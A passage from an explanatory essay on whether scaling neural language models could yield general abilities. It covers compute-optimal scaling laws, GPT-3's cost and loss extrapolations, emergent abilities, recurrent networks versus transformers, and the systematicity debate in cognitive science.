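| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 60% more weights than GPT-3 and gained almost nothing from them. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only match Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla as a test, using about the same compute as for Gopher but making the model a quarter of the size. It beat Gopher on nearly everything, including a broad set of exam questions called MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

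The correction shifted some of the difficulty from model size to the supply of text. By one of the three methods, a model with 10 trillion weights would need 292 trillion tokens, which is about what Villalobos and colleagues estimated as the whole effective stock of human text. The correction also removed most of the contradiction that had worried Kaplan and colleagues, because the amount of training text it called for grew fast enough to keep up.

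The exact floor is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they had reconstructed from the paper's graphs and got 1.82 instead of 1.69. The rule of 20 tokens per weight also minimizes only the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. A developer with millions of users wants a model that is cheap to run, and so trains a smaller one for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

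### GPT-3's size, cost and loss

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, people had reason to expect that making models larger would stop producing gains. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion weights, had improved on a model half its size by only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Some researchers concluded that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was not the way forward. Branwen, though sympathetic to scaling, had thought that the curves were starting to flatten and that models beyond 100 billion weights might be hard to justify.

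*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3 proper, had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2, and training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The loss followed the earlier power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend at the end. Kaplan's formula for compute, fitted to models no larger than GPT-2, gives a loss of about 1.76 nats for a run of this size, while the curve through the GPT-3 runs gives 1.73.

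Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about 5 million dollars at list prices, not counting the research that led up to it. This was a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a government or a large company. Training took only about twice the estimated compute for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Once trained, GPT-3 could write 100 pages for a few cents' worth of electricity.

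If one of Moravec's instructions counts as one operation, his estimate implies that a brain would need about 100 years to do as much computing as the GPT-3 training run. GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its input, but it was far less capable than a 20-year-old person. Matching the brain's total computation was therefore not enough, at least with this method and this estimate of the brain.

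### The factor of 2.2 million

Branwen tried to work out how much further scaling would have to go to reach human-level prediction. The calculation starts from the GPT-3 curve, with C in petaflop/s-days:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives a loss of 1.73. Branwen guessed that people make about half GPT-3's error, which would put their loss at about 0.86, and solved for the compute needed to reach it. The answer was about 8 billion petaflop/s-days, or 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about 10 trillion dollars at 2020 prices. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that amount in 2027, though Branwen thought most people would take this as a reason to expect the trend to break. If the cost of compute halved every 16 months, the price would fall to a billion dollars by about 2038.

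The essay calls the extrapolation irresponsible, with good reason. The factor of 2.2 million is only slightly more than the increase in compute needed to halve any loss on this curve, so the estimate depends on the guess that people have half of GPT-3's loss. The evidence for that guess was weak. One part was an unsourced statement by OpenAI that people have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, where GPT-3 had 3.0, or 1.92 with examples. The other was the extrapolated human perplexity of 12, which Shlegeris and colleagues later gave little weight.

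The essay also mixes units. It takes GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, converts it to a loss of 3.32, and says that GPT-3 halved this to 1.73. But 3.32 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. In consistent units, and with the 4.3 characters per token that Kaplan and colleagues measured on similar web text, the comparison looks like this:

| Predictor | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per character |
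|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| People, by Branwen's guess | 0.86 | 1.24 | 2.4 | 0.29 |

GPT-3's loss was therefore about 25% lower than GPT-2's, not 50%, and even 25% is approximate because the test texts differed. If anything, this makes the result more interesting, because the same large change in what the model could do came with a smaller drop in loss.

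The last row's human loss of 0.29 bits per character is hard to believe. It is less than half of Shannon's lower bound, and less than half of the 0.7 that the same essay gives for people elsewhere. If 0.7 is right, GPT-3 already had a lower loss than people. "Half the error" could just as naturally mean half of GPT-3's *perplexity*, which would reduce the required factor from 2.2 million to about 40,000. In the only direct comparison, people predicted web text worse than GPT-2.

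The other problem is that the curve has no floor, although loss can't fall below the entropy of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that entropy at 1.69 nats per token for their text. OpenAI's text and tokens were different, so the number doesn't carry over exactly, but if the floor were anywhere near it, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 0.86. A run with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute would also need about 1,800 trillion tokens by the rule of equal proportions, six times the effective stock of text. The extrapolation is best read as a sign of how little anyone could say in 2020 about how large a model general intelligence would need. It solidly implied only that loss would keep falling for a while at prices that rich companies could pay.

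### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have left open the more important question of what a model with that loss could do. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth does not show which technologies produced it.

GPT-3's arithmetic became the standard example. The version with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and solved fewer than 10% of the problems in every other category of arithmetic. The version with 175 billion got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. Memorised answers can't explain much of this, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of the training text. Answers to trivia questions, by contrast, improved steadily with size. People also found it steadily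 harder to tell the models' news articles from real ones, and were right only 52% of the time with GPT-3. No version could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If that is right, a developer can't know what the next model will be able to do before training it.

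Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right 50% of the time, the model solves 3% of the sums. At 70% per digit it solves 17%, at 90% it solves 59%, and at 98% it solves 90%, so steady improvement on the digits looks like a sudden ability to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a fairly smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests came from just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

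Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect. On the hardest round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model smaller than GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is chance, and GPT-3 scored 40%. The probability of the correct option may have been rising steadily as models grew, without overtaking the other two. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring might make gradual progress look like emergence.

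Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the cases in the collection, and their result makes it less mysterious that prediction training produces arithmetic. But it doesn't make new abilities much easier to foresee. People who use a calculator need all five digits to be right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. The smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody thinks of the ability beforehand and tests small models for it. At the end of 2020, Branwen could find almost no researcher willing to state which abilities a model with one or ten trillion weights would have.

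Forecasts of the loss became very accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, measured on a body of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is a floor on the loss, to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI claimed to have predicted only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance this way.

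### Returns to larger models since GPT-4

Two years after GPT-3, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the scaling curves had still not bent. Branwen also used work by Hoffmann and colleagues to predict that developers would stop adding weights to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, would remain the largest dense model. This has held up among models whose size is public. Most larger models since then are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their weights for each token.

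Compute still kept growing. OpenAI and xAI don't publish their figures, so the entries for GPT-4 and Grok 4 below are estimates by Epoch AI. The entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from applying the 6ND rule to its 33 trillion tokens and the roughly 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights that it uses per token.

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 1 |
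| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| Llama 3, largest version (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| Branwen's extrapolation | 7 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 million |

A large part of Grok 4's compute went into training by reward, so pretraining compute grew less than the total. The leading American companies have not published compute figures for their 2026 models.

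In late 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest laboratories were disappointed with their newest pretraining runs. Sutskever, who had speculated about brute force in 2011 and had since left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Karpathy, who had tried it early, put its pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's and found it slightly better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much per word of input as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and OpenAI soon stopped selling it to developers.

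The scaling laws predict much of this disappointment. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times the compute lowers the loss in Hoffmann's formula from 1.94 to 1.86, or by 4%. But most of that loss is the floor, and the removable part falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by 29%. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from the floor might be the better measure, because a small drop in loss near the floor could mean a large improvement in quality. Whether ten times the compute is worthwhile depends partly on which percentage tracks the abilities people want.

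GPT-4.5's test results fit both views. OpenAI reported that it solved 37% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained by reward to reason at length before answering, solved 87%. Larger pretraining still helped a great deal, but it had become a more expensive way to improve at mathematics than training a model to reason. Brown and colleagues had already written in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits, and had suggested adding reinforcement learning.

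Later models don't support the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of its technical leaders and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, attributed its improvement to better pretraining and better later training. He said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. A developer's praise for its own model is weak evidence, and "better pretraining" can mean better data and methods as well as more compute. But models have also improved greatly since then, and developers have continued to pretrain new ones instead of only adding reward training to old ones.

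Much of the progress seems to have come from something other than size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about 30 times GPT-3's compute, which on the old curve would lower the loss by 15%, yet it can write long working programs and solve mathematics problems far beyond anything GPT-3 could attempt. Cleaner text, more efficient designs and training by reward all contributed, but nobody has published an experiment at this scale that measures how much each one did.

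## Whether a different architecture was needed

Branwen also listed the design of the network as a possible cause of failure. If abstraction needed a different kind of network, more text and computing power would only bring the existing kind to its limit sooner. In 2011 the obvious choice for sequences was the recurrent network, which most researchers had stopped working on years before.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

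Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. A recurrent network can learn to use an earlier token only if the gradient reaches back to it. Take a network whose hidden state is a single number, with a recurrent weight u:

hₜ = tanh(w xₜ + u hₜ₋₁ + b)

A small change in the state at step t − 1 changes the state at step t by u(1 − hₜ²) times as much, where 1 − hₜ² is the slope of tanh. From step k to step t, these factors multiply:

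∂hₜ/∂hₖ = u(1 − hₖ₊₁²) × u(1 − hₖ₊₂²) × … × u(1 − hₜ²)

The slope is never more than 1, so the size of the product is at most |u|^(t−k). If u is 0.9, a state 100 steps back has at most 0.00003 of its original influence, and the gradient vanishes. If u is 1.1 and the slopes stay close to 1, the product approaches 14,000, and the gradient explodes. In a network with many units, a matrix replaces u, and the limit depends on how much it can stretch a list of numbers.

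A network with vanishing gradients learns short patterns but misses long ones, because only recent tokens produce normal corrections. Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in a 1991 thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis in 1994. According to Sutskever and colleagues, these results and the practical difficulties led to the "near abandonment" of research on recurrent networks.

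*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) demonstrated the problem with a simple task. The network read a long stream of symbols with an A or B near the beginning and another near the middle, and had to report the two letters in order at the end. Ordinary training failed on streams longer than 20 symbols. With an added penalty that kept the gradient about the same size as it travelled back, training succeeded every time on streams of up to 200 symbols. The trained network could also handle streams twice as long as those it had trained on.

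The LSTM solves the problem by changing the network. Its memory cell adds new content to the old instead of recomputing everything:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

Here c̃ₜ is the proposed new content, iₜ is the gate on new content and fₜ is the forget gate. Along this direct route, each step multiplies the gradient only by fₜ. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient is left after 100 steps.

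Other remedies changed only the training. Exploding gradients proved easy to control by clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever it exceeds a set size. *FlashRNN* (2024) describes the weights that cause explosions as rarely a limitation in practice. Sutskever and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks with Hessian-free optimisation, which takes into account how the slope of the loss changes, and reported that these networks beat LSTMs even on tasks that required long memory. This suggests that much of the trouble lay in the training rather than in what the networks could represent.

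The remedies made less difference on real text. When Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in a standard collection of English text, clipping reduced the loss from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character, and adding the penalty for vanishing gradients reduced it only to 1.41. The penalty helped more when the network predicted the character five places ahead, lowering the loss from 3.89 to 3.74. This is another case of long-range connections lowering the average loss only slightly.

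### A proof that recurrent networks can compute anything

While engineers struggled to train recurrent networks, theorists had proved that these networks could in principle compute anything a computer can. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a network that can run any program.

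The trick is to store the machine's memory in the digits of a few numbers. A Turing machine works on an endless tape, which two stacks can replace, one for each side of the current position. Only the top symbol of a stack is accessible. The network represents each stack as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1:

Add a 0: q → q/4 + 1/4

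Add a 1: q → q/4 + 3/4

Remove the top symbol s: q → 4q − 2s − 1

An empty stack has the value 0. Adding a 1 gives 3/4, and adding a 0 on top of it gives 7/16. To read the top symbol of a stack with value q, a unit calculates 4q − 2 and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Here 4 × 7/16 − 2 is −1/4, so the unit reads 0. Removing this 0 gives 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4 again. The unit can read the top symbol reliably because stacks with a 0 on top have values between 1/4 and 1/2, and those with a 1 on top have values of 3/4 or above.

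This network needs unlimited precision, because every added symbol takes two more bits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that an ordinary 32-bit number can hold only about 15 symbols. The network also needs unlimited time after reading its input, whereas a language model usually takes one step per token before it must predict. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that "linear time" in the proof only means time proportional to the Turing machine's running time, which has no fixed limit. Weiss and colleagues add that training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights.

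Under realistic assumptions, the networks are much weaker. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) shows that a simple recurrent network with limited precision and one step per token is equivalent to a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a machine cannot check whether a string of a's is followed by the same number of b's when the string can be any length, because it would need a separate state for every possible count.

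An LSTM can do this, because its cells can add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten cells on rows of up to 100 a's, and it counted correctly up to 256. Beyond that, small errors added up, for example when a cell adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b. A GRU, a similar network whose state cannot grow beyond a fixed range, began making mistakes at 39, well within the lengths it had trained on. The choice of network therefore affected what training could achieve, but miscounting is a much smaller defect than an inability to reason.

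### Networks with a separate memory

Many researchers expected reasoning to require something more like a computer, with a memory separate from the part that does the calculating. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, argued that machine learning had largely neglected external memory. Their design had a neural network, called the controller, that could read and change a table of numbers.

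A normal computer reads one memory location at a time, but a hard choice between locations gives training no gradient to follow. The Neural Turing Machine instead gives every row i of its table M a share wᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1, and reads a blend of all the rows:

r = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

The controller writes by partly erasing rows and adding new content in the same proportions. It can choose rows by their content or move from one row to the next, and training adjusts these choices along with all the other weights.

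In one experiment, the input was a list of random binary vectors followed by an end marker, and the network had to reproduce the list. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) reports that a Neural Turing Machine trained on lists of up to 20 vectors could still copy lists of 100, while an LSTM without external memory deteriorated rapidly after 20. The Neural Turing Machine had learned something like a short program, which wrote each vector in the next free row of memory and then read the rows back in order. When the task was to sort vectors by priority, it learned, without being programmed with a method, to calculate a location from each vector's priority, write the vector there, and then read through the memory in order.

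Memory Networks, also introduced in 2014 by Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook, stored sentences and learned which ones to look up to answer a question. In 2016 DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer added a record of which rows of its memory were free and in what order it had written to them. It learned to follow routes through random networks of stations with 98.8% accuracy, then applied this to the London Underground. The researchers' best LSTM reached only 37% on the first and easiest stage of training. DeepMind's relation network of 2017 compared every pair of objects in a scene and added up the results. It correctly answered 95.5% of questions about pictures of simple shapes, such as whether two objects were the same size, compared with 92.6% for people.

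These were impressive results on small, artificial tasks, but the networks were difficult to train. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015) reports that training often worked well when the memory was small, "although not always", and attributes the difficulty to blurry reading and writing, which let the memory's contents drift. Training was also slow, because what the network read at each step depended on what it had written earlier. A language model would also gain little from learning to sort vectors, since ordinary text seldom requires it. No experiment establishes which of these problems mattered most, but within a few years a simpler design had adopted the most useful part of the idea.

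### What attention changed

Attention was used for language before the transformer, as an addition to recurrent networks. Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one hidden state before translating it, so they did poorly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the translator access to a separate state for each source word, and it blended these states much as the Neural Turing Machine blended rows of its memory.

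The transformer kept this kind of lookup and dropped the recurrence. Its memory consists of the keys and values it computes for every token, which it never overwrites. It therefore only has to learn what to look up, whereas a Neural Turing Machine must also learn what to write before reading becomes useful. The transformer also compares all pairs of positions, as the relation network did with objects. The researchers who expected to need a memory and a way of relating things were partly right, though the transformer was much less like a computer than they had imagined.

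Direct access also shortens the gradient's path. In a recurrent network, the gradient must pass through 999 steps to get from the thousandth token to the first. In GPT-3, which has only 96 layers, it can cross any distance within a single layer. Each layer also adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which protects the gradient much as the LSTM's cell does.

Training in parallel brings a similar saving. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 could take in, a recurrent network needs 2,048 successive steps and GPT-3 needs only 96. This advantage disappears when a transformer generates text, because it produces one token at a time. It also needs more memory as the text grows. GPT-3 stores about 2.4 million numbers for each token, while an LSTM's state stays the same size.

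### Whether large LSTMs would have worked

Branwen thought recurrent networks would probably have succeeded too, given enough data and computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs with as many weights as the transformers predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well, but predicted later ones less well. In 2018, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues had similarly found that an LSTM used about 200 preceding words, but that word order affected its predictions only within the last 50.

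Kaplan and colleagues compared networks of equal size, not equal compute, so their results don't show how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats per token, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is compute, so the gap widens as models improve. Extrapolating these trends to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. An earlier analysis of published models had estimated 60.

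Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level of compute they assume for 2023. GPT-3 used more compute than that, but even a factor of 352 would have raised its estimated training cost from 5 million dollars to about 1.8 billion. These measurements are therefore compatible with the view that LSTMs could have done the same at greater cost, but in 2020 nobody was spending anything like that on a training run.

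The extrapolation is very uncertain. The networks had at most 29 million weights, and a loss of 4.4 nats is far worse than GPT-2's. Gundlach and colleagues' main calculation puts the gain by 2023 from all the improvements they studied at 3,360, but the estimate could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were a quarter larger or smaller. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which hides the LSTM's weakness on distant tokens, but training passed corrections back over only 32 steps, which may have handicapped the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also say that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have looked for them. Some earlier studies, including one by Hestness and colleagues, had found that a network's design hardly affects the slope.

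Even an LSTM with GPT-3's average loss might not have had GPT-3's abilities. It could have reached that average by predicting nearby patterns better and distant ones worse, in which case it might have been poor at following instructions or examples from several pages earlier.

Most other changes in design mattered less. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the slope barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. In *Recurrent Memory Array Structures*, Rocki (2016) gave each LSTM unit an extra memory cell and selected cells at random, which improved the loss on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia from 1.45 to 1.40 bits per character. The advantage disappeared on a gigabyte of text, where the new designs did no better than an ordinary LSTM. That network was still improving after two weeks of training, and Rocki thought it was too small for the data.

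### The return of recurrence

Recurrent networks have since become competitive again by borrowing from transformers. The xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, has cells that store a table instead of a single number and use keys, values and queries to write to it and read from it. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that can also process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. It compared this version with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with between 80 million and 7 billion weights. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute at every level tested, and the highest level was almost 100,000 times the lowest.

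Beck and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation that attention needs compared with the xLSTM's update, which means the same compute budget can train an xLSTM with more weights. When they took the best model of each kind at each budget and plotted loss against the number of weights, both designs fell close to the same line. This supports Branwen's view that size matters more than design, provided that the design trains efficiently. An independent test would be more convincing, because Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is an author, and several of the authors work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. The comparison also measures average loss, which may hide a weakness in recalling details.

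Every recurrent network has some weakness of this kind. If its state holds a million bits, it can't reproduce a random text of more than a million bits, because there are more possible texts than possible states. Attention avoids this by keeping the whole text available. Samy Jelassi and colleagues (2024) confirmed in experiments that transformers were much better than recurrent designs at copying text and looking up names in a phone book.

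Several companies have therefore combined the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Alibaba kept this arrangement for Qwen3.5 in 2026. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine recurrent layers for every attention layer. These models need less memory for long texts. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had used standard attention in only one layer out of eight, returned to it in every layer for its M2 model in late 2025. It said the mixed design had been worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Recurrence has become a practical way to save computing, but it is not yet clear how many attention layers it can replace without making a model worse.

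### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The fixed number of layers that makes transformers quick to train also limits what they can work out before giving an answer. Suppose five cups in a row are labelled A, B, C, D and E, and someone swaps them two at a time:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
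| Positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

A simple recurrent network can in principle follow any number of swaps. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state automaton with 120 states can track them by updating its state after each swap. A transformer has to compute the final arrangement from the whole list of swaps in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers in one pass can compute only what a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of stages can. This holds even if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, though nobody has proved it.

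The limit may exceed the length of the lists that people actually use. A transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, rather than follow the swaps one by one. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can use shortcuts of this kind, so a model with 96 layers might handle very long lists, although ordinary training might not teach it to do so.

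Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes the new arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the previous arrangement, however long the list is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can do anything a finite-state automaton can if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve within such a number of steps.

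Written steps help a recurrent network less. They give it more time, but it can't look back at what it wrote, so anything it needs later must still fit into its state. With realistic precision, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | In one pass | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Tasks that need only a fixed number of states, such as the five cups | More time but no more memory |
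| LSTM | The same, and counting | More time but no more memory |
| Transformer | Tasks that fit into a fixed number of parallel stages, which probably excludes the five cups for lists of every length | Far more, since it can reread what it wrote |

The limit comes from parallel processing rather than attention itself. In 2024 Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved that several newer recurrent designs, including the widely used Mamba, have the same limit in one pass. These designs can train in parallel because they simplify how each state depends on the one before, but they lose the older networks' ability to follow the cups as a result.

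Some proofs go further and show that language models that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. However, *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) acknowledges that its constructions need unlimited precision, as Siegelmann and Sontag's did. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is more realistic, because doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits to the precision required. But it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. People usually leave out most of their intermediate steps when they write, so the text a model learns from contains far more answers than complete workings.

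## Whether a predictor could learn abstract rules

The rule "swap the first two" works on cups, letters and newly invented words. A learner that has the rule can apply it to things it has never seen, unlike one that has only stored many examples of swaps. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether a neural network could learn such rules long before anyone trained one on web data.

### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

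In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". A tourist with a phrase book may know one sentence but not another made from the same words, while a speaker of the language understands both.

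Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this in terms of symbols. If the mind works on symbols, then a thought is a structure with parts, like loves(John, Mary), and the machinery that fills the two places can also fill them in the opposite order. Networks in general need not have this property. In the simplest kind, one unit is active for "John loves Mary" and a separate unit for "Mary loves John", and a designer can just as easily build a network that has only the first. A network might still be systematic, either by accident or because its units carry out operations on symbols. In the second case, they argued, the symbols explain the systematicity and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network: it either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to a language of thought.

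Several researchers tried to build networks that escaped the dilemma. Paul Smolensky represented John and Mary as lists of numbers, j and m, and the roles of lover and loved as two more lists, a and p. The whole thought is then a single table of numbers:

T = j aᵀ + m pᵀ

If a and p have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying T by a gives back j, so the network can still recover who does the loving. "Mary loves John" is m aᵀ + j pᵀ, a different table made from the same parts. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such codes don't explain why everybody's thought is systematic, because a network can use them but doesn't have to. David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones using only compressed codes for whole sentences, and it succeeded on some sentences that were not in its training. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists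 half a dozen such models and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

Kenneth Aizawa later pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". This seems right, and it weakens the argument as a case against networks in particular. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also asking why human minds are systematic as a matter of course, whereas someone building an intelligent machine needs only a network that becomes systematic through training. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still objects that current designs mostly neither require nor rule out systematicity, and that the techniques for adding it are "auxiliary hypotheses". That is a fair complaint about a theory of the mind, but it doesn't limit what a trained model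 can do.

### Copying a number that ends in 1

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the argument into a prediction that anyone could test. In work from 1998 that he expanded in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0:

| Stage | Input | Correct copy | Network's typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
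| Training | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| Test | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

People who see the training examples nearly always copy the odd number correctly. The network fails because of the way training adjusts weights. In a network with one layer, the correction to the weight between input digit j and output digit k is proportional to

(tₖ − yₖ) × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the input digit, yₖ is the network's output and tₖ is the correct output. The last input digit is always 0 during training, so this product is 0 and the weights from that digit never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training pushes the network's last output down whatever the other digits are. Learning to copy the first three digits can't help the network copy the last one, which has its own weights. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise within the range of their training examples but not outside it, because they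 have no variables, meaning placeholders that can stand for anything.

Gary Marcus and three colleagues found in 1999 that seven-month-old babies can recognize a pattern in syllables they haven't heard before. After listening to sequences such as "ga ti ga" for two minutes, the babies could tell new sequences of the same form, such as "wo fe wo", from sequences like "wo fe fe".

"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit the training examples equally well. Marcus's result is therefore about which rule a learner adopts, and that depends on the learner's design. If a network uses the same weights for every digit, learning to copy the first digit also lets it copy the fourth. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and attention can pass along the information at each one.

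Networks trained on text could also generalise to new combinations in a looser way. Baroni and Hahn, in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Wikipedia text from which they had removed the spaces. They then retrained them without any word containing either of two letter pairs, such as "fu", which Italian allows, and "ft", which it doesn't. The retrained LSTM gave "fu" 30 times the probability of "ft", although it had seen neither and t is more common than u. It had evidently learned that u behaves like other vowels. A simple classifier using the LSTM's internal state could also distinguish Italian nouns from verbs with the same ending, such as "altare" (altar) and "cantare" (to sing), with 95% accuracy after only ten examples of each. Baroni presented these as the favourable results and said he would give the less favourable evidence in a later talk.

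### Jumping twice

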